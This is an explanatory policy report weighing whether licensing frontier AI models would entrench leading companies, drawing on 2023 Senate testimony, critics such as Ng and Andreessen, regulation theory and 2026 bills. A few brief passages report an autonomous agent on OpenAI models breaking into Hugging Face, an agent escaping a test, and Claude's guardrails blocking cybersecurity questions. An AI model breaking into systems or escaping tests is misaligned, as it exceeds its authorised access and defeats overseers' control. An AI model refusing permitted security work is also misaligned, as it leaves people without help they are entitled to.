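# Whether licensing frontier AI models would entrench today's leading AI companies

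## What a license for frontier AI would be, and who has proposed one

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that is among the most capable of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are among the few companies able to build one. No US federal law requires them to get permission before training or releasing such a model. Some people who fear that advanced AI could cause mass death, or even human extinction, want governments to require companies to get a license first. Critics, including the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun and many open-source developers, object that licensing would protect the companies already in the lead.

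### Licenses and lighter rules

People in this debate use "license" for anything from paperwork to a government veto. Here it means permission from a public authority, without which it is illegal to train or release a model. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Lindsey Graham drew a comparison to nuclear power, where nobody can build a reactor without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (transcript in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI*, 2023).

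Under a registration rule, a developer only has to tell the authority what it is building, and the authority cannot refuse the registration. A disclosure rule requires the developer to publish facts about its model or its safety practices. In an audit, an outside examiner checks the developer's conduct against a standard. Liability applies after something has gone wrong. In Graham's example, you can sue the makers of a ladder if it fails.

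If officials do nothing, a developer cannot release its model under a licensing rule, but it can under registration, disclosure, audit or liability rules. Several American bills from 2026 would give an official emergency power to halt a dangerous model. This is not licensing either, because the model is lawful until the official acts. The categories can overlap, since an audit requirement becomes a license if the law forbids developers from releasing a model until they pass the audit.

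### Before training or before release

A company would need a development license before training a model, and a deployment license before releasing it or putting it to wide use. Gary Marcus, a New York University professor emeritus who also testified in 2023, wanted a review before deployment, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of new drugs. The developer would have to make a safety case, showing outside scientists why the benefits outweigh the harms.

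A check at release does not cover what a company does with a model internally. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The breach began with an unreleased model during an internal test, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A deployment license probably would not have covered that model, though a development license might have.

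Regulators cannot examine a model before it is trained, so a license for training has to depend on something the developer knows in advance. The usual choice is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out while training the model. A developer can estimate it from the number of chips and the length of the run. Lawmakers set a compute threshold, such as 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), above which the rule applies.

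Compute is a rough measure of how dangerous a model is. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told senators in 2023 that a compute threshold would be the easiest to set, but that it would have to move as researchers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred to base the regime on what a model can do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create novel biological agents. These abilities can be tested only once a model exists, so a capability threshold suits a license to deploy a model better than a license to develop one.

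Open-weight models would also be difficult to license. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training, and whoever has them can run the model. OpenAI keeps the weights of its strongest models to itself and its partners and sells access to the models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can copy, run and alter the model. If an agency withdrew a license from a company that sells access, the company could switch the model off. But nobody could recall the copies of an open-weight model from thousands of private machines, so the agency would in effect have only one chance to decide, before the weights were published.

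### What Altman asked for in 2023

Altman brought licensing before Congress on 16 May 2023, when he testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. In his written statement, he cautiously suggested that the government should consider "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above some threshold of capability.

Aloud he went further. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three concrete reforms, and the Digital Watch transcript records Altman's answer:

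- a new licensing agency for the most capable systems, with the power to revoke a license it has granted;
- safety standards, with specific tests that a model has to pass before deployment, for instance on whether it can copy itself and escape "into the wild";
- independent audits, by experts from outside both the company and the agency.

That is a license in the full sense, with audits on top.

Altman wanted the license for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do, and not for the models of the day. He said this in reply to Senator Mazie Hirono, who doubted that any licensing scheme could cover so vast a technology. He also wanted to spare small developers the heaviest duties, and told Senator Jon Ossoff that a new law should not stop smaller companies, open-source models or researchers working at a smaller scale. When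 Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with an agency, Altman warned of a burden that a company like his could handle and a smaller one could not, and said that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. But small developers would still have to "comply with things", because a smaller model can also cause great harm.

Senator Cory Booker pressed Altman on corporate concentration. Altman expected only a small number of companies to build models at the frontier, and saw both benefit and danger in that. He said fewer companies are easier to watch, but there have to be enough to give consumers a choice.

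The other witnesses disagreed about licensing. Marcus backed a licensing agency. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI, not for the technology itself. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (O'Brien, 2023) reported that she disagreed with the call for an AI regulator. When Graham questioned her, she conceded that some tools might need a license. Altman had moved away from licensing by 2025.

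### The link to extinction

On 30 May 2023, two weeks after the hearing, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety said in a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Altman, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

The sentence is relevant to licensing because of who signed it and what they were asking for at the time, although it doesn't mention licensing or any other policy. On 22 May OpenAI had called for an international authority to inspect and audit AI systems above a certain capability, test them against safety standards and restrict their deployment. According to a summary by the law firm Pillsbury, this authority would focus on "existential risk" and leave issues such as speech to individual countries.

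The link also rests on an argument. When a ladder breaks, the injured person sues, and the manufacturer builds better ladders. A disaster that killed a large part of humanity would leave no such chance to correct the mistake. Someone who thinks that outcome at all likely will therefore want a check beforehand, and will consider a fine or lawsuit afterwards close to useless. The argument depends on how likely the disaster is and whether an agency could spot a dangerous model in time, and signatures don't settle either question.

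### Three claims inside one charge

At the hearing, Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to plead for regulation. A company that does so may lead people to suspect that it expects to profit. People usually state this suspicion as a single charge, but it contains three claims.

One claim is that the companies seek licensing because they would gain from it. Another is that licensing would entrench incumbents, whatever anyone intended, by making it harder for entrants to displace the companies already selling frontier models when the rule begins. The third is that the industry might later steer the licensing agency toward its own interests and away from the public's, which economists call regulatory capture.

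Any of these can be true while the others are false. A company may lobby for a rule out of greed and misjudge how the rule will affect it. Legislators with no stake in any AI company may write a rule so expensive to follow that only the largest developers can afford it. A captured agency may go easy on every company, which is bad for safety but does little to protect incumbents from new rivals. Lobbying records are evidence of motive, while compliance costs, size thresholds and the history of other licensed industries are evidence of effect. Judging the danger of capture requires looking at who appoints, pays and staffs the agency.

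Marcus supported a licensing agency, but he told Welch that the obvious peril was regulatory capture. He then described rules that accomplish nothing and are so burdensome that "only the big players can do it". His answer treated two of the claims as one, since a heavy burden would keep small developers out even if officials favored no company.

### Proposals from May 2023 to December 2026

The label after each date applies the definitions above.

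- 16 May 2023, license. Altman asks the Senate for a licensing agency.
- 22 May 2023, partly a license. OpenAI proposes an international authority with power to restrict deployment.
- September 2023, license. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the May hearing, publish a framework that includes a licensing regime under an independent oversight body.
- January 2026, disclosure. A California law takes effect under which large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's law follows in January 2027, and Illinois adds yearly independent audits from 2028, as Tam notes in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.
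- 2 June 2026, voluntary. President Trump orders a framework under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' early access to a model. The order expressly authorizes no mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.
- 4 June 2026, audit. The draft Great American AI Act would subject leading developers to audits twice a year, Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported.
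- 23 July 2026, shutdown power. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain serious incidents.
- Summer 2026, audit and emergency power. The FRONTIER Act grows out of the June draft.
- September 2026, blocking power. Senate negotiators want a duty of care for AI companies and authority to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
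- September 2026, ban and pause. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduce the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.
- 1 October 2026, license. Representative Pramila Jayapal proposes federal charters for AI companies, in a framework that Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes.
- 5 November 2026 (date of report), audit. Under a draft bill from Anthropic, registered evaluators would review developers and only a federal judge could halt a model, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains.
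- 10 November 2026, close to a deployment license. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduce the American AI Security Act.
- 19 November 2026, disclosure and emergency power. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer publish an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) presents as a floor that states may exceed.

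Gottheimer's bill is a borderline case of licensing. A developer would have to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model, along with information on its training, safety tests and deployment plans, before first release and again after any substantial modification. Reviewers would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. They would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, and the developer could generally deploy the model only after acting on the agency's recommendations. These requirements amount to a deployment license, but MeriTalk reports that the developer may go ahead if the government misses its deadline.

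The Sanders–Casar bill would stop the development of systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal safety and review process is running, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. If that process granted permission for individual models, a development license would replace the pause. Trump's framework is labeled voluntary, but whether it truly is was among the unanswered questions Hess (2026) listed in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*.

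None of the federal bills had become law by late November 2026. Gottheimer's was before the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees, the Kill Switch Act was before Homeland Security, and both versions of the Sanders–Casar bill were in committee. Jayapal had not introduced a bill, and the text of the SAFE AI Act was not yet available. Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic author, was rewriting it and might go on without her Republican partner, according to the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

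Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections, but Trump can still veto its bills. Lau and colleagues put the incoming Democratic majorities at no fewer than 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so even with every member voting and every Democrat in favor, a licensing law would need about 30 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to survive one. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) judges the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain for this reason. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), expects federal bills on model safety, incident reporting and kill switches, but does not list licensing among them. Representative Ted Lieu wants his Kill Switch Act passed before the old Congress ends in early January 2027, when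 any bill that has not become law lapses and has to be reintroduced.

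## The charge that licensing would protect the companies already in the lead

Within six months of Altman's testimony, three prominent figures in the technology industry accused companies like his of using the fear of extinction to keep rivals out. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, made the accusation in June 2023. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made it in October. Open-source developers such as Jeremy Howard made similar arguments.

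### What Ng and LeCun said

In an interview with the Australian Financial Review, Ng said that some large companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted him as saying that fear of extinction and burdensome licensing were two bad ideas that together made a "massively, colossally dumb idea". He thought licensing would crush innovation.

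Ng doesn't oppose all regulation. *Keep Open Source Free!*, his newsletter letter from November 2023, distinguishes the technology from its applications. A foundation model is technology, while a chat service or a medical device built on that model is an application. He wanted good rules for applications and none that slow down work on the models. A license to train or release a model would regulate the technology, so it conflicts with his position however lightly an agency applies it.

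The same letter complicates his charge. Ng wrote that few of the senior American officials he spoke to thought extinction was a realistic risk, and that the topic tended to make them roll their eyes. They worried about disinformation, and some wanted to keep open-source models away from the country's adversaries. If so, officials in Washington were not acting out of fear of extinction in 2023, regardless of who was spreading that fear. Ng thought the European Union took it more seriously.

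On 29 October 2023, according to text reproduced by DailyAI, LeCun posted that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He was replying to Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against the risks of advanced AI. He accused Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio of supplying the lobbyists with arguments, a milder accusation than lobbying for profit. If regulation killed open-source AI, he wrote, a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control people's "entire digital diet".

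LeCun attributed the companies' behavior to a "superiority complex", the belief that only they could be trusted to develop AI safely, The Decoder reported in *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*. Someone with that belief could lobby for licensing sincerely, so LeCun's account of the motive differs from Ng's, in which the companies stir up fear to avoid competition.

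Both men inferred what the companies wanted largely from what the companies stood to gain. The same reasoning applies to the critics. Meta was giving away the weights of its Llama models and would have been hurt by rules against open release, and Andreessen's firm had invested in AI startups.

### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen's version of the charge rests on an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Some American towns and states had laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to close for the day.

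Yandle was trying to explain what he had seen in government in the 1970s, when he reviewed proposed federal rules. He had expected businesses to welcome his efforts to remove expensive regulations, but some industry representatives were afraid he would succeed. He concluded that companies often want protection from competition and new technology, and that a carefully written rule can provide it while the public believes the rule serves only the public interest.

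In his essay for a16z, his venture capital firm, Andreessen called people who sincerely fear AI "Baptists" and companies that would profit from regulation "bootleggers". He suspected that some Baptists were also bootleggers, since universities and think tanks pay people to work on AI risk. He expected regulation to produce "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" (quoted in Fudzilla, 2023), protected from startups and open source.

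In Yandle's story, "both parties gain" because the bootleggers sell more and the bars do close on Sunday. Andreessen changed the story so that the bootleggers win and the Baptists are left wondering what went wrong. If AI licensing worked like Yandle's Sunday laws, incumbents would profit and the public would also be safer, and a legislator would have to decide whether the added safety justified the advantage to incumbents. To reject licensing outright, Andreessen needs to show that the safety rule would fail or that the danger doesn't exist.

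His main example of a failed rule is the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law of 2010. He wrote that Congress sold it as the end of banks that were "too big to fail", and that the same banks have since become much larger. This doesn't show that the law made them grow, but a narrower claim has better support. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarized the economist Sam Peltzman's view that Dodd-Frank's administrative costs led many smaller banks to exit.

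The Baptists and bootleggers story is also too easy to apply. Almost any safety rule has some idealistic supporters and some company that profits, so finding both in the AI debate doesn't establish who is driving it. Yandle himself called his theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999).

### Which steps need the risk to be overstated

Put together, the critics' argument against licensing has four steps:

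1. The risk that AI will cause human extinction is speculative.
2. Because the imagined harm has no limit, people can use it to justify any barrier.
3. Barriers cost newcomers more than they cost established companies.
4. The companies describing the risk are established, so they gain.

Andreessen defends the first step by calling the fear of AI unscientific. He asks what evidence would count against it, and says its proponents offer no testable hypothesis and cannot say how anyone would know that danger was near. He also argues that AI is mathematics and code that people control, and that it has no goals of its own.

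The second step values a safety rule at roughly the harm it guards against, multiplied by how much it lowers the chance of that harm. Suppose a license lowers the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by one in a million. The license is then worth a million dollars, which a legislator can compare with its cost. If the harm is infinite, the license and every other rule that might help even slightly are worth more than any cost, so nobody can object that a rule is too expensive.

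If the risk is real and serious, the first step is false and the second is much weaker, because the danger may justify a strict rule. But part of the second step still holds, because a license that does nothing to lower the risk has no safety value, however terrible the disaster would be.

The third and fourth steps don't depend on the risk. Peltzman's example is the Food and Drug Administration, which makes companies prove that new drugs are safe and effective. Unsafe drugs are a real danger, and the rule may do good on balance, but a large company can bear the cost of the trials far more easily than a small innovator. Andreessen makes the same point about AI when he writes that the bootleggers use the Baptists as cover even when the Baptists are right.

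Licensing may still entrench incumbents. But if the risk is real, that harm has to be weighed against the lives licensing would save, and it is no longer enough on its own to reject the policy.

In 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had become much better at finding weaknesses in software, Ng wrote in his newsletter, The Batch, that the danger of attackers exploiting them was "a legitimate risk". He judged President Trump's order that June, which set up voluntary early access to new models, a close call but a reasonable compromise. He maintained the charge of regulatory capture, writing that a real risk gives lobbyists an even more powerful weapon than an imaginary one. He still described human extinction from AI as a science-fiction narrative.

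Ng used hair braiding to show how a real risk leads to bad rules. A braider with poor hygiene can pass on lice, so many American states require hundreds of hours of training for a license. Ng would prefer no regulation to rules like these. The example works because the harm is rare and mild, so it doesn't help with a harm that is rare but enormous, which is how supporters of AI licensing see extinction.

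### Stigler's theory of why industries want regulation

Andreessen's and Yandle's arguments rest on an older theory from the Chicago economist George Stigler. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for the industry's benefit. He treated regulation as a product. In his account, the state has a power to coerce that no company has, and industries compete to have that power used in their favor.

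Stigler listed four things an industry might want from the state: money, control over the entry of new rivals, action against substitute products (or in favor of complementary ones), and fixed prices. Money looks the most attractive, but a subsidy draws in new companies that want a share of it. Control over entry keeps the gains with the companies already there. Stigler predicted that every industry with enough political power would seek this control, and cited the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed one new trunk airline since 1938.

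Voters could in principle stop this, but each voter loses only a little from any one rule and has little reason to study it, while the companies concerned have a great deal at stake. Carrigan and Coglianese explain in their review of the theory, *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, that these companies can offer politicians campaign money and jobs for party members.

A license for frontier models controls entry to the market. A rule that makes open-weight models hard to release would restrict a substitute, much as butter producers in Stigler's example want to suppress margarine. Ng's complaint about open source is mostly about substitutes, since many developers of open models don't compete at the frontier.

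Parts of Stigler's theory weigh against the charge. He thought that politics gives small companies more influence than their share of the market would. When the American government handed out quotas for imported oil in 1959, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 percent of the oil they processed and the largest only 3.8 percent. Small AI developers might likewise win exemptions from a licensing law, and Altman was already proposing some in 2023. Stigler also noted that regulation subjects an industry to slow, expensive procedures and gives outsiders a say in its affairs.

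Stigler's evidence was thin. In the early 1930s American states limited the weight of trucks, and he found stricter limits where railroads made shorter hauls and so competed more with trucks. He took this as a sign of the railroads' influence. Carrigan and Coglianese reply that states with longer hauls may simply be thinly populated, so heavy trucks endanger fewer people there. They also point out that many industries have fought expensive regulations and lost, and that Congress deregulated airlines and trucking within a decade or so of Stigler's article. In their view, he assumed without showing it that an industry's interest and the public's must conflict.

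Stigler's theory gives a reason to scrutinize any license that an industry requests, but deciding whether a particular license serves the industry requires evidence about that license.

### A license that concentrates the industry and still fails

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI poses risks, but think licensing would handle them badly. They explain why in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, an AI as Normal Technology article written when GPT-4 was among the best models.

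Narayanan and Kapoor begin with enforcement. Someone with bad intentions can train a model without a license, so the government would have to watch data centers for large training runs. This gets harder every year because training gets cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed level of performance fell 44-fold. Training Falcon, then one of the best open language models, took 60 days on 384 Nvidia A100 chips, and they put the cost at less than a million dollars.

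That estimate is on the low side. The run used about 553,000 chip-hours, which would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million at the cloud prices they cite, $1.44 to $4.10 per chip-hour. They expected bulk buyers to pay less than the hourly price. A great many organizations could afford even the higher figure.

They conclude that licensing would help for at most a few years, until too many people could afford a model of any given capability. They allow that licensing only models above a compute threshold might be more feasible. Their argument about falling costs applies to a fixed level of capability, and the best model of the day can remain very expensive while last year's gets cheap. Licensing could therefore remain feasible for frontier models longer than for models at any given level of danger.

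Critics of licensing argue both that the government can't stop unlicensed developers and that a license would protect incumbents. These claims are compatible because the dangerous developers who would break the law are mostly not the honest ones competing with incumbents. A criminal group might train a model in secret, but a startup needs investors, cloud contracts and customers, none of which it can easily get for an illegal product.

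Narayanan and Kapoor then argue that concentration would create risks. If thousands of apps run on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all. If every employer screens applications with the same model, a candidate it misjudges is rejected everywhere. A few providers would also gain great power to decide what speech is acceptable and, through their models' conversations with users, to influence what people believe. And licensed companies could dismiss their critics in policy debates as outsiders who don't understand the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have a wide range of academics, companies and nonprofits build and test the best models, with guardrails for open-source AI.

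A 2026 cyberattack illustrates the danger of relying on a few suppliers. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform needed an AI model to help decode the attack. It could not use Anthropic's Claude models, whose guardrails block many questions about cybersecurity, so it used GLM, an open Chinese model, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. If only a few closed models had existed, their guardrails could have left Hugging Face without help.

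It is unclear how much of this licensing would cause. Narayanan and Kapoor note that thousands of apps already depended on GPT-3.5, which happened without licensing. Their argument holds only if licensing would make the industry noticeably more concentrated than the cost of chips already does. Someone who thinks extinction is likely might also accept every risk Narayanan and Kapoor list in exchange for a small reduction in the risk of extinction.

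### The objection from a former licensing official

Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees more than three million licenses to use the airwaves, from 2013 to 2017. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), he described a license as an act of exclusion and compared it to a "golden ticket" for the company that holds it. In his experience, airwave licenses began as a way to protect the public and ended up protecting the businesses that held them.

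The comparison with radio is imperfect because two stations can't broadcast on the same frequency in the same place, so a license for one shuts out the other. An AI agency could license every developer that met its standard. Licensing could still exclude rivals if the standard were too expensive to meet or the agency applied it unfairly, but it doesn't necessarily lead to either problem. Wheeler acknowledges that AI models are not scarce in the way the airwaves are, but he uses this to make a different argument, that open models would let people do without a license what licensed companies do with one. He compares open models to pirate radio and recalls that his agency found an illegal station in a Brooklyn attic, made up of a laptop and a transmitter.

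Wheeler would keep two parts of Altman's proposal, safety standards and a new agency to enforce them, and drop the license. The standards would cover every provider of AI, including small ones. His model is the FCC's certification of devices that emit radio signals, including toys such as Tickle Me Elmo. But if a company may not sell a toy until it has the certificate, the certificate is very close to a deployment license. Wheeler seems to object mainly to giving a few large companies a special privilege.

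### The cartel charge of 2026

By July 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all publicly called for regulation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observed that these companies already had the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, and that startups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

In September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", asking the leading companies to slow down together and to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. He also wanted regulation to cover every American frontier company, so that it would bind companies that would not do this voluntarily. Within a day Altman promised to accept the same evaluators, and Elon Musk endorsed the call. Amodei's plan would be a licensing proposal only if the regulation forbade work without prior approval, but critics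 answered it with the arguments they had used against licensing.

David Sacks, who had been President Trump's AI czar, replied, "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel." The columnist Erick Erickson quoted the reply in Townhall and took Sacks's side. The American Conservative made the cartel charge at greater length in October.

Andreessen had already used the word "cartel" in 2023, to mean a group of companies that the government shields from newcomers. The 1890 Sherman Act forbids something different, an agreement among competitors to restrain trade, and companies that agreed to slow down their work might break it. Amodei knew this and asked for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law to cover "certain kinds of safety conversations". He wanted the government to mediate the companies' discussions, or at least to enable them. Critics in 2026 could therefore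 object to an actual request rather than rely mainly on a prediction, as critics had in 2023.

The American Conservative explained why a slowdown might be profitable for AI companies. Each company spends enormous sums on training because its rivals do, and OpenAI's losses were growing even as its revenue rose. If all the companies slowed down, each could spend less without being overtaken. Members of a cartel are always tempted to cheat, but evaluators inside every company would catch those who did. The magazine compared this arrangement to the old railroad cartels, which lobbied for published rates so that no member could offer secret discounts.

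Yet a company that sincerely feared a race would need the same evaluators, because it would be foolish to slow down based only on a rival's promise, so the arrangement is consistent with either motive. It is more useful to examine what the waiver would allow. Customers lose nothing if two companies tell each other how an AI agent escaped from a test, but they wait longer and may pay more if the companies agree on when to release their next models, whether or not the delay also makes them safer.

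A voluntary slowdown would also be a poor way to make money if outsiders could catch up. Erickson put Meta's open models about four months behind the best closed ones, a lead that would soon vanish if only the leaders paused. The plan would therefore protect the leaders only if the rules also slowed their rivals. Amodei wants to bind every American frontier company and is interested in coordinating with China, whose cheap open models compete with Anthropic's. Both positions are consistent with a wish to protect the leaders, but they are equally consistent with a belief that the technology is dangerous in anyone's hands.

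Much of the rest is assertion. The American Conservative only "wonders" whether open-source models are the real target. Erickson listed financial ties between Anthropic's investors and groups that advocate for AI safety, and suggested an organized campaign. Shared funders are a reason to ask questions, including about the evaluators' independence, but they don't show that anyone coordinated. Erickson disclosed at the end of his column that Claude, Anthropic's model, had reached the column's conclusion and written nearly all of the text, so the column is weak evidence for the claims it doesn't source.

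Erickson argued that an audit costs about the same whether a company is large or small, so it burdens a startup more. Liability grows with what a product does and how many people it harms, so it would burden Anthropic heavily. On this argument, a company that wanted protection from rivals should favor audits and avoid liability. In his essay, Amodei called for audits and, according to Erickson, did not mention product liability. That omission is weak evidence by itself, but the positions that Anthropic and its competitors have taken on actual liability bills would be a fair test of the argument.

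## The case for licenses that limit corporate concentration

Anti-monopoly campaigners doubt that the AI industry has the healthy competition that critics say licensing would damage. The Open Markets Institute's *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest* names Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI as the leading companies, and lists surveillance, job losses and the capture of public infrastructure among the dangers of their power. These companies took the lead without any licensing law. If they needed a license to operate, the government could require them to give up some of their power in exchange.

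### Where the power lies

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. At the time, someone who asked ChatGPT a question was using an application that drew on OpenAI's GPT-4 model. The model ran in Microsoft's cloud, on chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese company TSMC made.

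The lower layers are the most concentrated. The two law professors cite estimates that Nvidia had between 80 and 95 percent of the market for AI graphics chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate cloud computing. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines that print the smallest chips.

The professors worry most about companies that use their power in one layer to win in another. Suppose a cloud company charges a rival developer $10 for the computing behind a service, then sells its own version of the service for $9. The rival can't match that price without losing money, however good its model is.

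Supporters of these licenses doubt that open-source AI will bring enough competition, as Ng and others hope it will, because developers of open models still depend on the chip and cloud companies. Those companies can also profit from open software, as Amazon did in 2019 when it launched a paid database service based on the open-source MongoDB.

Leading companies' positions are less secure in AI models than in the layers below them, chips and the cloud. Sitaraman's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* describes how DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, surprised the American giants by matching or beating their models with a fraction of the resources. If newcomers can do that, the case for intervening is weaker for models than for chips and the cloud.

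### Rules for AI that resemble rules for railroads

Antitrust law already forbids some abuses of market power, but Narechania and Sitaraman think it works too slowly. The government has to bring a separate case against each company, usually after the harm is done, and the Supreme Court has made such cases hard to win. In 2009, the Court rejected a complaint that AT&T charged rival internet providers a high wholesale price for its lines while selling its own service cheaply, because it held that AT&T had no duty to deal with these rivals in the wholesale market.

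They would add rules that apply in advance, many of them borrowed from the regulation of railroads, telephones and other utilities:

- **Separation** keeps a company out of certain lines of business. A 1906 law, the Hepburn Act, stopped railroads from carrying goods for companies in which they held a stake, because a railroad would favor its own cargo. For AI, the professors suggest separating cloud computing from the models and applications that run on it.
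- **Equal access** requires a company to serve all customers, including its competitors, on the same terms and at published prices. Regulators sometimes set the prices too.
- **Interoperability** makes it easier to switch. People can change telephone companies without losing their number, and a common interface could let an app developer replace OpenAI's model with Google's.

Separation is the easiest of these to enforce, because a regulator can more easily tell whether a company is in a forbidden business than whether it treats every customer fairly. But a separated cloud company could still turn developers away or overcharge them, so the professors see equal access as a complement to separation. They leave open whether to separate chips from the cloud, because combining them might have benefits. They also suggest a public cloud service and user-owned cooperatives.

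None of these rules requires a license. The Hepburn Act, for example, simply banned the practice. In one passage, Narechania and Sitaraman suggest licensing the people who use cloud services or models, to keep out bad actors, but they concede in a footnote that this might raise barriers to entry. Their article is therefore good support for regulating the structure of the industry, but the case for licensing developers needs a further argument.

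### Making developers justify their systems first

The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale argue that developers should have to justify high-risk AI systems in advance, instead of leaving others to deal with the harm afterwards.

The difference between licensing and liability matters most when the evidence is poor. A developer wins a lawsuit if the victim can't prove what went wrong. Licensing requires the developer to justify the system before releasing it, and keeps the system off the market if the developer can't. This puts the burden of proof on the company, which knows the most about its product and can best afford to study it.

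The argument is about harmful systems, so it applies to concentration only if an agency also makes companies justify their market power. Licensing could even favor incumbents, because a company with millions of users has years of records to show an agency, while a newcomer would have to produce its evidence before earning anything from the product.

Zhang (2024), in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, argues that licensing may be unnecessary for many of the risks of chatbot output, and even "toxic" to competition and innovation. Someone who gets a false or biased answer from one chatbot can consult another, or a newspaper, and Zhang thinks enough competition among these sources would reduce much of the harm. Zhang would rely on transparency and audits, with further rules for privacy and copyright, where the market may fail.

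This is a reasonable objection to licensing chatbots for bias or misinformation, but a weak one to a license meant to prevent mass death. If one model helps a terrorist make a pathogen, many people could die even if every competing model would have refused.

### Jayapal's National AI Charter

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat who co-chairs the Monopoly Busters Caucus, has proposed the most detailed plan for using a license against concentration. She announced the idea at a hearing in September 2026, where she said that even the heads of AI companies believed the technology could lead to human extinction, according to News India Times' *Congresswoman Jayapal Hosts Hearing On Big Tech And Surveillance AI*. Jayapal treats such warnings as a reason to put the companies under public control, while Andreessen and Sacks treat them as a sign that the companies want protection.

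Rep. Pramila Jayapal published her National AI Charter Act framework on 1 October. She has called it a bill, but it is a policy outline that she has not introduced in Congress. Every AI company would need a federal charter to do business in the United States, according to her office's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026). The framework combines a charter like the ones national banks hold with the kind of testing the government requires for nuclear materials.

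A company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, Broadband Breakfast reported. Smaller companies would apply to a new National AI Charter Authority. Every charter would need reapproval after ten years, and a company that broke the terms could lose its charter and have to close.

The charter licenses the company, but high-risk AI systems would need a second permission, which this report calls a deployment license. A developer could get one only by demonstrating the system's safety in an isolated government testing facility. In *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), an article for the competition-policy newsletter The Capitol Forum, Jayapal wrote that companies could not deploy a model that might escape human control or help build weapons of mass destruction.

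The terms on concentration are unusually strict. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both, which is similar to the separation Narechania and Sitaraman propose between the cloud and models. A chartered company also couldn't operate in search or social media, or own businesses in sectors such as retail, banking and pharmaceuticals. The framework would ban shared executive boards, cross-ownership of shares and exclusive bundling deals. A company that used its dominance to suppress competitors or lock in its users could be ordered to separate.

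### Who would lose power

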